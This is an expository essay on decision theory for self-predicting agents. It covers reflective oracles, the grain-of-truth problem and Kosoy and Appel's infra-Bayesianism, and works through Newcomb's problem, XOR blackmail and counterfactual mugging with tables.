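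He also proves that no agent can be sure of choosing well by this standard. Suppose there are n boxes, and a predictor that knows the agent's beliefs puts a prize in the first box that the agent thinks it has at most a 1/n chance of taking. Such a box always exists because the probabilities add up to 1. The agent can work out which box it is, but must think there is at least a 1 − 1/n chance that it will take a different one. With ten boxes, an agent that gives each a probability of 0.1 knows that the prize is in the first. If it were more confident that it would take the first box, the predictor would put the prize in another. Hoang notes that AIXI escapes this result only because nothing in its environment can respond to its uncertainty about its own choice.

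### Giving Bayesian agents a grain of truth

A more ambitious Bayesian answer is to include the other agents in the list of hypotheses. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that this can work for Bayesian players of a game that repeats forever. If each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives positive probability to the others' actual policies, the players eventually play an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its policy alone. It is hard to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

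*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy cooperates until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A Bayesian whose prior covers only these policies always has a best response among them. But if the class also includes "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move", the Bayesian's best response is no longer in the class. Expanding the class again changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, and so on.

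Reflective oracles break this circle. They are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A question to the oracle has the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" Suppose T asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability, so T outputs each digit half the time and neither answer is wrong.

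Leike and colleagues use as hypotheses all the environments that programs with such an oracle can generate. They show that the agent's weighted average of these environments is itself one of them. They also show that a program with the oracle can follow an optimal policy in any of them by asking the oracle which act has the higher value and accepting a random answer when there is a tie. Agents of this kind therefore have a grain of truth about one another, even though they are equally powerful. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.

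Kosoy told Filan that an agent can't predict something that is predicting it. The reflective-oracle results show that this isn't true of all conceivable agents, since two agents with the oracle can each have accurate probabilities for what the other will do. Her argument applies to agents that must compute their own predictions.

Even with a grain of truth, agents can behave badly. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, in which two agents each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. The second can already predict the first's pattern and could win every round by showing the opposite. But neither agent knows what game it is playing, and each has a prior on which departing from its current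 policy will very probably leave it with no reward forever, so neither experiments and finds out that it is wrong.

*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that agents using this method converge to an approximate equilibrium even if they don't know the game. But random experiments can do permanent damage, and Meulemans and colleagues consider safe exploration an open problem.

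They construct a *reflective universal inductor* for their self-predicting agents. This is an ideal predictor that averages over every program in a very large class, including programs that consult the inductor. They prove that a consistent predictor of this kind exists, so an agent's prior can give nonzero probability to the true world (a "grain of truth") even when that world contains the agent. Unlike reflective oracles, the construction requires all the agents to use the same prior and limits how many steps ahead each can plan.

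Self-prediction can also make a bad belief harder to correct. An ordinary Bayesian may avoid an act because it expects the act to cause a disaster, whereas an agent that predicts itself may avoid the act because taking it would be evidence that it lives in a bad world. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that would make such an agent keep following that policy.

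No real computer could run these agents exactly. A program can approximate a reflective oracle, but it can't determine when its provisional answers have become accurate. Meulemans and colleagues see neural networks trained on records of interacting agents as a practical counterpart, because such a network can predict what agents will do without simulating each one's model of the others. They consider it an open problem to train these networks to approximate Bayesian prediction reliably, starting from a prior that favours simple worlds.

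## How does infra-Bayesianism represent a predictor?

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents that can't hold an exact model of their environment. A hypothesis in this theory can be a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses by maximin, taking the option with the highest worst-case expected utility. An agent facing the Predictor could therefore leave the forecast open instead of modelling how the Predictor works, but if it does only this, it takes both boxes.

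### Why maximin alone is not enough

Suppose the credal set contains every probability q, from 0 to 1, that the million is in the opaque box. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and two-boxing has $1,000,000q + $1,000. Both are lowest when q is 0, where one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000, so two-boxing is the maximin choice.

This is the dominance argument again, since each q in the set applies to both options. The agent knows that the forecast will match its choice, but the credal set leaves that information out, and making the set larger wouldn't restore it.

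Bell and colleagues give the environment the agent's policy as another input, so it can respond to the policy. Kosoy and Appel found that a set of ordinary environments, which respond only to acts, can represent the same dependence on policy. The agent evaluates each policy by its minimum expected utility across the set, so different policies can have different worst environments. With the right set and the right utilities, the worst environment for each policy is the one in which the Predictor has forecast that policy.

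### The Nirvana trick

Kosoy and Appel construct the set like this:

1. List every deterministic policy the agent could follow.
2. For each policy, make an environment in which the Predictor has forecast that policy and acted on the forecast, whatever the agent really does.
3. Give the agent infinite utility if it ever does something that contradicts the forecast.

They call the infinitely good outcome Nirvana, and the method the *Nirvana trick*. Newcomb's problem has two policies and so two environments.

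| | Forecast of one-boxing | Forecast of two-boxing | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The infinities replace the $0 and the $1,001,000 in the original table. Each row now has its minimum where the forecast is correct, so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

Marking Nirvana as infinitely good removes it from the worst-case calculation rather than making it the agent's goal, because an infinite value can't be the minimum of a row that also contains a finite one. Kosoy and Appel describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary called Murphy, who would never pick an environment that gives the agent infinite utility.

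If wrong forecasts were instead worth minus infinity, both rows would have a minimum of minus infinity and the agent would have no reason to prefer either option. An agent that judged options by their best case could use this penalty, and it would also take one box. The trick therefore doesn't explain why the agent should assume the worst. The usual reason for doing so is that if the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected utility is guaranteed to be at least the minimum.

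In Newcomb's problem, this guarantee depends on the Predictor being right. If the Predictor wrongly expected two-boxing, an agent that took one box would get nothing, with no infinite reward to make up for it. An agent that knows the Predictor is imperfect needs a different pair of environments. If the Predictor is wrong one time in a hundred, the agent can model the forecast in each environment as always correct but give the box a 1 percent chance of being filled the wrong way. One-boxing then has a lowest expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in UDT.

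In the original problem, any value above $1,000 for Nirvana would lead the agent to one-box, so the reward doesn't have to be infinite. Nirvana must be worth much more if the agent would rarely do anything to contradict a false forecast. For example, if a false forecast costs the agent $1,000 and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of contradicting it, Nirvana must be worth about $1 billion to outweigh the loss. An infinite reward is large enough whenever that chance isn't zero. Kosoy and Appel also considered a version in which Nirvana gives the highest ordinary reward forever, which is mathematically simpler and fits better with learning theory but covers fewer problems.

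The infinite version works only for deterministic policies. An agent that one-boxed with probability one half would contradict either forecast half the time, so its expected utility would be infinite in both environments. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by treating any source of randomness as part of the environment. The agent chooses deterministically whether to consult a coin, and its hypothesis describes how the coin behaves. The agent can still randomise, but it has to consider that the coin may be biased, predictable by Death, or unavailable.

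### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent that learns something has to revise its credal set. In Bayesian updating, the agent discards the part of its probability distribution that conflicts with the evidence, then scales up the rest so that it adds to 1. One possible way to revise a credal set is to do this to every distribution in it.

Suppose one distribution gave the evidence a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. After rescaling, the two would count equally, although the first predicted the evidence fifty times better. Leaving both unscaled, so that the first sums to 0.5 and the second to 0.01, would preserve this difference, but the worst case would then nearly always come from the second distribution. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, that distribution can't give any option a value above 0.01. The agent would therefore choose mainly according to the distribution that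 predicted the evidence least well.

The second distribution looks so bad because nearly all the utility it promised was in cases that didn't happen. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each distribution with a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is an unnormalised distribution, which needn't add to 1. The second part, b, is the utility the agent would have expected if the evidence had been different, weighted by the probability of those cases. If f(x) is the utility of an option when the outcome is x, the value of the option is:

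min over pairs (m, b) of [ Σ m(x) × f(x) + b ]

When the agent learns that event E has happened, it removes the outcomes outside E from m. It multiplies the probability of each removed outcome by its utility and adds each product to b.

In one example, someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees how it lands and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in and has no probabilities for them.

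| Coin | Agent's answer | Reward in world 1 | Reward in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | "Heads" | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Heads** | "Tails" | 0 | 1 |
| **Tails** | "Heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Tails** | "Tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent can see that it should answer "tails" if the coin lands tails. This is better in world 1 and makes no difference in world 2. It then has to decide what to say if the coin lands heads:

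- answering "heads" would be worth 1 in world 1 and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 in world 2
- answering "tails" would be worth 0.5 in world 1 and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in world 2

The lowest values are 0.3 and 0.5, so the agent plans to say "tails" either way.

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent now considers only the rewards still available, "heads" has a worst case of 0.1 and "tails" has a worst case of 0, so the agent abandons its plan. It would have paid beforehand for a contract to prevent this, as a CDT agent would in Newcomb's problem.

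With the pairs, the agent remembers that it would have said "tails" after tails. This makes b equal to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in world 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in world 2. In both worlds, m still gives heads a probability of 0.5. Answering "heads" is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in world 1 and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 in world 2, while "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. These four values are the same as before the toss, so the agent says "tails".

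This result is general. Updating divides each expected utility into a part the agent can still affect and a part it can't, and the total stays the same. If two policies differ only in what the agent does after some observation, the one that looked better before the observation will still look better after it. This property is called *dynamic consistency*.

A Bayesian agent doesn't need b because it has only one distribution. Adding the same b to every option or rescaling them all doesn't change which is best. A credal set can have a different b for each distribution, and these differences can change which distribution gives the worst case.

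One drawback of the rule is that the agent needs to know its utilities and what it would have done if the evidence had been different, whereas a Bayesian can update its beliefs without knowing either. Someone who has just seen heads might also ask why the rewards for tails should still matter. Defenders reply that one could equally ask why a Bayesian's beliefs should agree with its earlier ones, and that guarantees about learning are measured from the agent's starting point. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a Bayesian in an ordinary problem makes the same choice whether or not it cares about the toss that didn't happen. In counterfactual mugging the choice depends on whether the agent cares, so someone who refuses to pay Omega has the same reason to reject this rule.

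### Contradictions as missing probability

A newer version of the theory removes the imaginary reward. It uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of utilities, so the worst case is the highest expected loss.

A *contribution* is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction, such as the agent taking both boxes when a perfect Predictor has forecast that it will take one. An outcome that can't happen causes no loss, so the missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss. This is equivalent to giving contradictions the highest possible utility. For example, if utility is 1 minus loss and 40 percent of the probability is missing, giving that 40 percent a utility of 1 makes the expected utility 1 minus the loss contributed by the other 60 percent.

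A *supracontribution* is a set of contributions that meets four conditions:

- it contains the contribution that gives every outcome zero
- it is closed
- it is convex
- if it contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one

The last condition never changes the worst case, because reducing a contribution can't increase its expected loss. A credal set becomes a supracontribution once all the smaller contributions are added. A distribution can also belong to a supracontribution partially. If the set contains 0.6 times the distribution but no larger multiple, the distribution belongs to it to degree 0.6.

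To represent a predictor, the agent uses a *supra-POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the full state. In a supra-POMDP, the starting state and the result of each act are given by supracontributions instead of single distributions. For a Newcomblike problem, each state records the forecast policy and everything the agent has observed so far. The forecast is completely open at the start. When the agent acts, there are three possibilities:

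- If the act agrees with the forecast policy, the forecast stays the same and the rules of the problem give the probabilities of the next observation.
- If the act contradicts the forecast policy, all the remaining probability disappears.
- If the game is over, a new game begins with the forecast open again.

The agent compares its policies by their highest expected loss over all possible forecasts. It needs to know the rules that connect each forecast to what happens next, but not how the Predictor makes its forecast or how likely each forecast is.

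### Three problems

The table gives the expected losses for the original Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, all with a perfect Predictor. The "wrong forecast" column gives the expected loss from whatever probability remains after contradictions are removed.

| | Correct forecast | Wrong forecast | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb: take one box** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
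| **Newcomb: take both** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Blackmail: refuse** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Blackmail: pay** | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| **Mugging: pay** | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| **Mugging: refuse** | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |

In Newcomb's problem, winning $1,000,000 counts as a loss of 0 and winning $1,000 as a loss of 1. The agent acts only once, and if that act contradicts the forecast, no probability remains. The agent therefore takes one box.

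In XOR blackmail, a loss of 1 stands for $1,000,000 of termite damage, so the $1,000 payment is a loss of 0.001. Suppose the agent's policy is to pay. If the blackmailer forecasts payment, the letter arrives in the 99 percent of cases without termites, and the agent pays. The other 1 percent have termites and no letter. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099. If the blackmailer wrongly forecasts refusal, the letter arrives only when there are termites. The agent then pays, which contradicts the forecast, so the 1 percent of cases with termites is excluded. The remaining 99 percent have no termites, no letter and no loss.

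Suppose the agent's policy is to refuse. If the forecast is correct, the expected loss is 0.01, from the 1 percent of cases with termites. If it is wrong, the letter arrives in the 99 percent of cases without termites, and the agent contradicts the forecast by refusing. Only the 1 percent of cases with termites and no letter then adds to the expected loss, which is again 0.01. The agent refuses because 0.01 is less than the 0.01099 for paying.

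In counterfactual mugging, the outcomes range from paying $100 to receiving $10,000, a difference of $10,100. On a scale from 0 to 1, receiving $10,000 is a loss of 0, paying $100 is a loss of 1, and getting nothing is a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. Contradicting Omega's forecast also counts as a loss of 0. If Omega forecasts correctly, an agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and an agent that refuses has an expected loss of 0.990, since it gets nothing either way. If Omega wrongly expects a refusal, the paying agent gets nothing after heads and contradicts the forecast after tails, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.495. If Omega wrongly expects payment, the refusing agent has no loss, because it receives $10,000 after heads and contradicts the forecast after tails. The agent pays because its worst-case expected loss is 0.5 if it pays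 and 0.990 if it refuses. A loss of 0.5 is an average gain of $4,950, the same as in the UDT calculation.

With a fair coin, an agent that pays Omega has nearly the same expected loss whether the forecast is wrong (0.495) or right (0.5). A biased coin can make a wrong forecast much worse. Suppose the coin lands tails only 10 percent of the time. An agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.1 if Omega is right. But if Omega wrongly expects a refusal, the agent gets nothing on heads, and its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.990 = 0.891. The agent still pays, because refusing has a higher worst-case loss of 0.990. But it values paying at an average gain of $1,000, while the true average against a perfect predictor is $8,990.

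The infinite version of Nirvana would avoid this mistake, because any chance of contradicting a forecast would rule that forecast out. In the newer version, repeated play helps, because the agent has another 10 percent chance of contradicting the same false forecast each time Omega makes it. After ten rounds, only about 35 percent of the probability would remain, so a long series of false forecasts soon stops being the worst case.

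The agent doesn't have to be certain that it faces a predictor. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a prior over several hypotheses, each with its own set. It values a policy by averaging the worst cases under each hypothesis, weighted by the prior. Suppose utilities are again in dollars and the agent gives probability w to the hypothesis with a perfect Predictor. Under the only other hypothesis, the opaque box's contents are unrelated to the agent's choice and completely uncertain, so the worst case is that the box is empty. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000w, and two-boxing is worth $1,000w + $1,000(1 − w) = $1,000. The agent takes one box if w is above 0.001.

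The same supra-POMDP describes any number of games in a row, and one-boxing is the best policy for all of them. If a learning agent includes this supra-POMDP among its hypotheses, its average regret under that hypothesis can approach zero only if it learns to take one box. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied may instead end up taking both.

### Where the trick comes from

Appel later showed that the infinite reward, which can look like an arbitrary device for getting the right answer, follows from a more general way of turning a description of the world into advice for an agent.

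A hypothesis can describe the world from outside, as a set of probability distributions over complete histories that include the agent's own acts. It can also describe the world from the agent's point of view, by giving the consequences of each policy the agent might choose. The agent can get from the first description to the second by supposing that it follows a policy and updating on that supposition. EDT does something similar when it calculates the probability of an outcome given an act.

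The infra-Bayesian update requires a utility for the cases it rules out. When the agent observes a coin toss, it uses the utility it would have expected from the other result, which keeps it consistent with its plan. But when it considers one of its own acts, it has no reason to care how well it would have done by acting differently, so it needs a fixed value for those cases. The obvious candidates are the lowest and highest possible utilities.

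Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1. One distribution in the set gives the agent a probability of 0.2 of doing some act, and another gives it a probability of 0.8. If the removed cases count as 0, the act's value under the first distribution is at most 0.2, so that distribution usually determines the worst case, even though it gave the act a low probability. If the removed cases count as 1, the act's value is at least 0.8 under the first distribution and at least 0.2 under the second, so the second usually determines the worst case. This is more sensible, because the agent then predicts the act's consequences using the distribution that gave the act a high probability.

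Counting the removed cases as 1 is the same as sending the agent to Nirvana whenever it contradicts the hypothesis. If utilities have no upper limit, the removed cases count as infinity instead. This fits the usual convention that the minimum of an empty set is infinite, since a contradiction leaves no possibilities to minimize over. The Nirvana reward therefore follows from updating on the agent's own behaviour by a natural rule, although someone who rejects maximin will not find that rule compelling.

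In this construction, a state can be a complete history, which Appel calls a *destiny*. If the agent takes the next act in the history, it receives the next observation. If it acts differently, it reaches a contradiction and receives the highest utility. The agent influences the world by acting in ways that contradict bad histories, leaving only better ones.

The construction also applies to Demski and Garrabrant's agent that always goes left because it believes only a cosmic ray could make it go right. Let going left be worth 0.4, going right 0.5, and being hit by a cosmic ray 0. The agent's choice depends on how its hypothesis treats the agent's behaviour.

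| Hypothesis | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| **One distribution: the agent goes left with probability 0.999, and otherwise goes right because of a ray** | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| **Two distributions: the agent means to go left, or it means to go right, and either way there is a 0.001 chance that a ray reverses its choice** | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |
| **Two distributions: the agent certainly goes left safely, or it certainly goes right and is hit by a ray** | 0.4 | 0 |

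Under the first hypothesis, the agent goes right only if a ray hits it, and that outcome has zero utility. But going right has a probability of only 0.001, and the removed 0.999 counts as having the highest utility. The agent therefore goes right because doing so was unlikely under its hypothesis. The result happens to be good here, but the same reasoning could lead the agent to launch nuclear weapons because it had been confident that it wouldn't.

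The second hypothesis does not specify which way the agent intends to go. The worst case for going right is the distribution in which the agent intends to go right, which gives a value of 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005. In the worst case for going left, the value is 0.4006, so the agent goes right for the correct reason. Under the third hypothesis, going right really does bring a cosmic ray, and the agent sensibly goes left.

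An agent should therefore have Knightian uncertainty about its own acts, with each act likely in at least one distribution. This is reasonable because the agent can look at any prediction it has made about itself and then do something else. When it uses its beliefs to predict its own decisions, it has the same difficulty as it would in predicting another agent with more computing power.

The method also avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem. If every distribution gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, updating on that act leaves no probability mass and assigns the act the highest possible utility. The agent therefore takes the $10 and refutes the hypothesis, so a false certainty about its own behaviour is no longer self-fulfilling. But the agent still relies on its hypotheses to predict the consequences of each act. If its set includes a distribution in which it takes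 the $10 and receives nothing, maximin will make it take the $5.

### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

In Newcomb's problem, the Nirvana trick gives the same answer as an EDT agent that is certain the forecast will be correct, because both compare only the two cases in which the forecast is right. The infinite reward may therefore be an elaborate way of using conditional probabilities.

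The methods differ on XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, where the agent observes something before it chooses. Assuming the forecast is correct, the next table divides the expected loss into the part from the situation the agent observes and the part from other situations.

| | Loss in the observed situation | Loss in other situations | Total loss | EDT's loss after observing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
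| **Blackmail, letter received: pay** | 0.00099 | 0.01 | 0.01099 | 0.001 |
| **Blackmail, letter received: refuse** | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| **Mugging, after tails: pay** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Mugging, after tails: refuse** | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

EDT ignores losses in situations other than the one observed and divides the first column by the probability of the observation. Paying the blackmailer then looks a thousand times better than refusing. The infra-Bayesian agent also counts the termites that a paying agent would have when no letter arrives, which makes refusing better. In counterfactual mugging, the infra-Bayesian agent includes the $10,000 that its policy of paying would have earned after heads, so it pays where an EDT agent refuses.

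The infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choices as a UDT agent in all three problems. This agreement is intentional, because Kosoy and Appel designed the Nirvana trick to represent the problems that UDT was meant to solve. Unlike a UDT agent, an infra-Bayesian agent can update on what it sees and still carry out the policy it would have chosen at the start.

The three problems therefore distinguish infra-Bayesianism from ordinary EDT, but not from the updateless version of EDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe. An agent following that theory also takes one box, refuses the blackmailer and pays Omega. The remaining difference is that an updateless EDT agent has to have a single prior, while an infra-Bayesian agent can leave parts of its environment without probabilities.

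The worked examples make little use of this freedom. They leave the forecast open but specify exactly how each forecast affects the agent and require the forecast to be correct. The betting game against Omega better illustrates what credal sets add, because it leaves Omega's choice of question completely open.

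## Where does the infra-Bayesian answer fall short?

When both boxes are transparent, the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't always agree with a UDT agent. Whether it does depends on what the Predictor forecasts.

In the *empty-box version*, a perfect Predictor leaves the second box empty if the agent would take both boxes when it sees that box empty, and otherwise puts $1,000,000 there. In the *full-box version*, the transparent problem discussed earlier, the Predictor puts the million there only if the agent would take one box when it sees the money.

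In the empty-box version, the best policy is to take only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. The Predictor fills the second box because this agent would leave the $1,000 if that box were empty, so the agent collects $1,001,000. In the full-box version, the agent should take only the second box when it sees the million. Its choice on seeing an empty box doesn't matter, because it won't see one.

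The table gives each policy's loss when the forecast is correct, and its highest loss over all possible forecasts once the agent has ruled out contradictions. In the empty-box version, $1,001,000 is a loss of 0 and $1,000 is a loss of 1. In the full-box version, $1,000,000 is a loss of 0, $1,000 is a loss of 0.999, and $0 is a loss of 1.

| Agent's policy | Empty-box version, correct forecast | Empty-box version, highest loss | Full-box version, correct forecast | Full-box version, highest loss |
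|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one whatever it sees** | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| **Take both whatever it sees** | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| **Take one if it sees the million, both if not** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| **Take both if it sees the million, one if not** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The method finds the best policy in the empty-box version. If the Predictor wrongly expects an agent with this policy to take both boxes on seeing an empty one, the Predictor leaves the box empty. The agent then takes one box, which contradicts the forecast, so the method rules that case out.

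In the full-box version, suppose an agent would take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing an empty box, but the Predictor wrongly forecasts that it would take both in either case. The Predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both, as forecast. Because the agent never sees the million, it never contradicts the forecast, so an infinite reward for contradictions wouldn't help.

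The lowest loss that any policy can guarantee is therefore 0.999, although a loss of 0 was possible. Always taking both boxes guarantees the same 0.999, so maximin gives the agent no reason to follow UDT and FDT in leaving the $1,000 behind when it sees the million. The driver in Parfit's desert would cause the same problem if she never misjudged anyone. In the worst case, she wrongly expects the agent not to pay and leaves it in the desert, where it cannot show that it would have paid.

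### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates the two versions is *pseudocausality*. An outcome is a complete history of what the agent observes and does. It is compatible with a policy if every act in it is the one the policy would choose at that point. A problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π* such that:

- if every outcome that policy π could produce, given a correct forecast, is compatible with π*, then π is optimal too

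In other words, a worse policy must sometimes lead the agent to do something that π* wouldn't.

The full-box version has two optimal policies, and both fail this test:

- Always taking both boxes produces one outcome, in which the agent sees an empty box and takes both. The optimal policy of taking one box on seeing the million and both otherwise would do the same in front of that empty box.
- Taking both on seeing the million and one otherwise also produces one outcome, in which the agent sees an empty box and takes only that. The optimal policy of always taking one box would do the same.

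The empty-box version passes. Its only optimal policy is to take one box if the second is empty and both if it is full. An agent that always takes one box finds the second box full and takes only the million, when the optimal policy is to take both. Under the other two policies, the agent takes both boxes when the second is empty, when the optimal policy is to take one. The original Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging also pass.

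Suppose the game is repeated, and each round counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1. By a theorem, if the problem satisfies pseudocausality, the lowest average loss the infra-Bayesian agent can guarantee approaches the lowest possible with correct forecasts as γ approaches 1. Policies that are optimal by the infra-Bayesian standard in this limit are also optimal for the actual problem.

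Suppose an agent follows π* while the Predictor keeps forecasting some other policy. If that policy could lead to an act that π* wouldn't choose, the agent has a fixed chance of contradicting the forecast in every game, so the probability left for the false forecast shrinks towards zero. If it couldn't lead to such an act, pseudocausality implies that the forecast policy is also optimal, so the false forecast doesn't lower the agent's payoff.

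The theorem is about the long run. In a single game of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, the agent still greatly undervalues paying, even though the problem satisfies pseudocausality.

Kosoy is inclined to think that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed when pseudocausality fails. If an agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, its hypothesis implies that it will never see the million. If it sees the million anyway, a learning agent should discard that hypothesis and act on its other ones. She thinks that still following the old policy would be "too updateless", and that a fair decision problem should satisfy pseudocausality. She suspects that no learning agent could do well without a restriction of this kind, but hasn't proved it.

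This defence is incomplete, because seeing the million refutes the hypothesis only for an agent that would take both boxes. An agent that would take only one expects to see the million in every game, so it can leave the $1,000 behind without acting on a refuted hypothesis. The problem is that maximin doesn't favour this policy.

A critic in one online discussion argued that the full-box version shows that the whole method is circular. In the critic's view, the designer marks which cases the agent should ignore, so the agent gets the right answer only because the designer put it in. The agent does get the correlation between forecast and choice from its hypothesis. But an EDT agent also needs to know about this correlation and still pays the blackmailer, so the rest of the method does make a difference.

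### A Predictor that makes mistakes

The full-box version becomes easier if the Predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake. Suppose it still puts the million in the box with probability ε when it forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the million. This gives the agent a chance to see the million and contradict a false forecast. An agent that takes both boxes can also win $1,001,000, so we scale the losses from 0 for winning that amount to 1 for winning nothing. Winning $1,000 is then a loss of 0.999, and winning $1,000,000 is a loss of about 0.001.

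Suppose ε is 0.1 and the Predictor always forecasts that the agent would take both boxes. An agent with the good policy takes one box if it sees the million and both otherwise. With probability 0.9 it finds an empty box and wins $1,000. With probability 0.1 it sees the million, takes one box and contradicts the forecast. Only outcomes that never contradict the forecast count towards the loss, and after n games these have a total probability of 0.9ⁿ, so the average loss per game is $999,000 × 0.9ⁿ.

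| Number of games | Good policy, false forecast every time | Always taking both, correct forecast every time |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| **2** | 0.809 | 0.899 |
| **10** | 0.348 | 0.899 |

The two policies tie in a single game, and the good policy is better from two games onwards.

Forecasting two-boxing every time is only one possible worst case. In a long series, a few false forecasts do more harm than many, because a contradiction in any game removes the entire history, including the losses from earlier games. Over 100 games, 100 false forecasts would give an average loss of 0.00003, but nine false forecasts and 91 correct ones would give about 0.035.

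With k false forecasts, the total extra loss is roughly k × 0.9ᵏ, which never exceeds 3.5. False forecasts therefore add no more than about three and a half games' worth of loss, however long the series. The agent's average loss approaches 0.001, the same as if it won $1,000,000 every time.

The good policy takes longer to guarantee a low average loss when the Predictor is more accurate. It can guarantee an average loss below 0.1 after 35 games if ε is 0.1, but only after about 370 if ε is 0.01. If ε is zero, it can't guarantee this after any number of games. Adding a little noise therefore helps an agent that will play many times, but not one that will play only once.

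### Why assume the worst?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why the agent has to reason from the worst case, since a best-case rule with the opposite penalty also leads it to take one box. He wondered whether many rules might work as long as they didn't average over everything.

Kosoy agreed about Newcomb's problem but replied that worst-case reasoning guarantees the agent a minimum expected utility, which best-case reasoning doesn't. The guarantee extends to an agent with several hypotheses if they are learnable, meaning roughly that the agent can eventually do almost as well as if it had known from the start which was true. Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, almost any guarantee one might want can be expressed as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

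This is a good reason for someone who wants guarantees to use maximin, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must put guarantees ahead of average results.

Shah also thought that a belief should reflect the facts, and that caution is a separate matter. Suppose another agent chooses the odd-numbered bits in a sequence, and we suspect that it chooses 1 slightly more often than 0. A cautious gambler might bet a small amount on 1, but an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet on them.

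Kosoy answered that if utility is proportional to money, an agent with an ordinary credal set should always bet either everything or nothing on a single gamble. More general infra-Bayesian beliefs allow intermediate bets. In her example, the agent has $0.50 and can bet at even odds. One measure in its set gives outcome 0 a weight of 3, and the other gives outcome 1 a weight of 1. If it bets x on outcome 1, the values are:

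- under the first measure: 3 × (0.5 − x)
- under the second measure: 0.5 + x

The lower of the two is highest at x = 0.25, where both are 0.75, so the agent bets half its money. Shah objected that this means starting from the cautious behaviour and finding a set to justify it, when the set should come from the facts. Appel suggested that the agent hold several hypotheses, including some in which the odd-numbered bits are partly predictable. It could then bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

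The agent may also be ruinously cautious. Suppose it is playing a gambling machine and a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, the worst case always includes a strike, so it may spend its time saying goodbye to people instead of playing.

Appel accepted this for an agent whose only hypothesis places no constraints on the meteor. But suppose the agent gives 95 percent of its prior to the hypothesis that it faces an ordinary gambling machine and 5 percent to the hypothesis that anything could happen. In the worst case under the second hypothesis, the agent dies whatever it does, so that hypothesis lowers the value of every option by about the same amount and has little effect on the choice. Kosoy likewise says that infra-Bayesianism assumes the worst only about things the agent can't learn. An agent can learn, for instance,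 that it is very unlikely to have a stroke in the next few seconds.

This works if the agent can do almost nothing about the disaster. If hiding in a bunker would save it from the meteor, the bunker is much better under the pessimistic hypothesis, and the decision depends on how much weight that hypothesis has. The agent then relies on its prior much as a Bayesian does.

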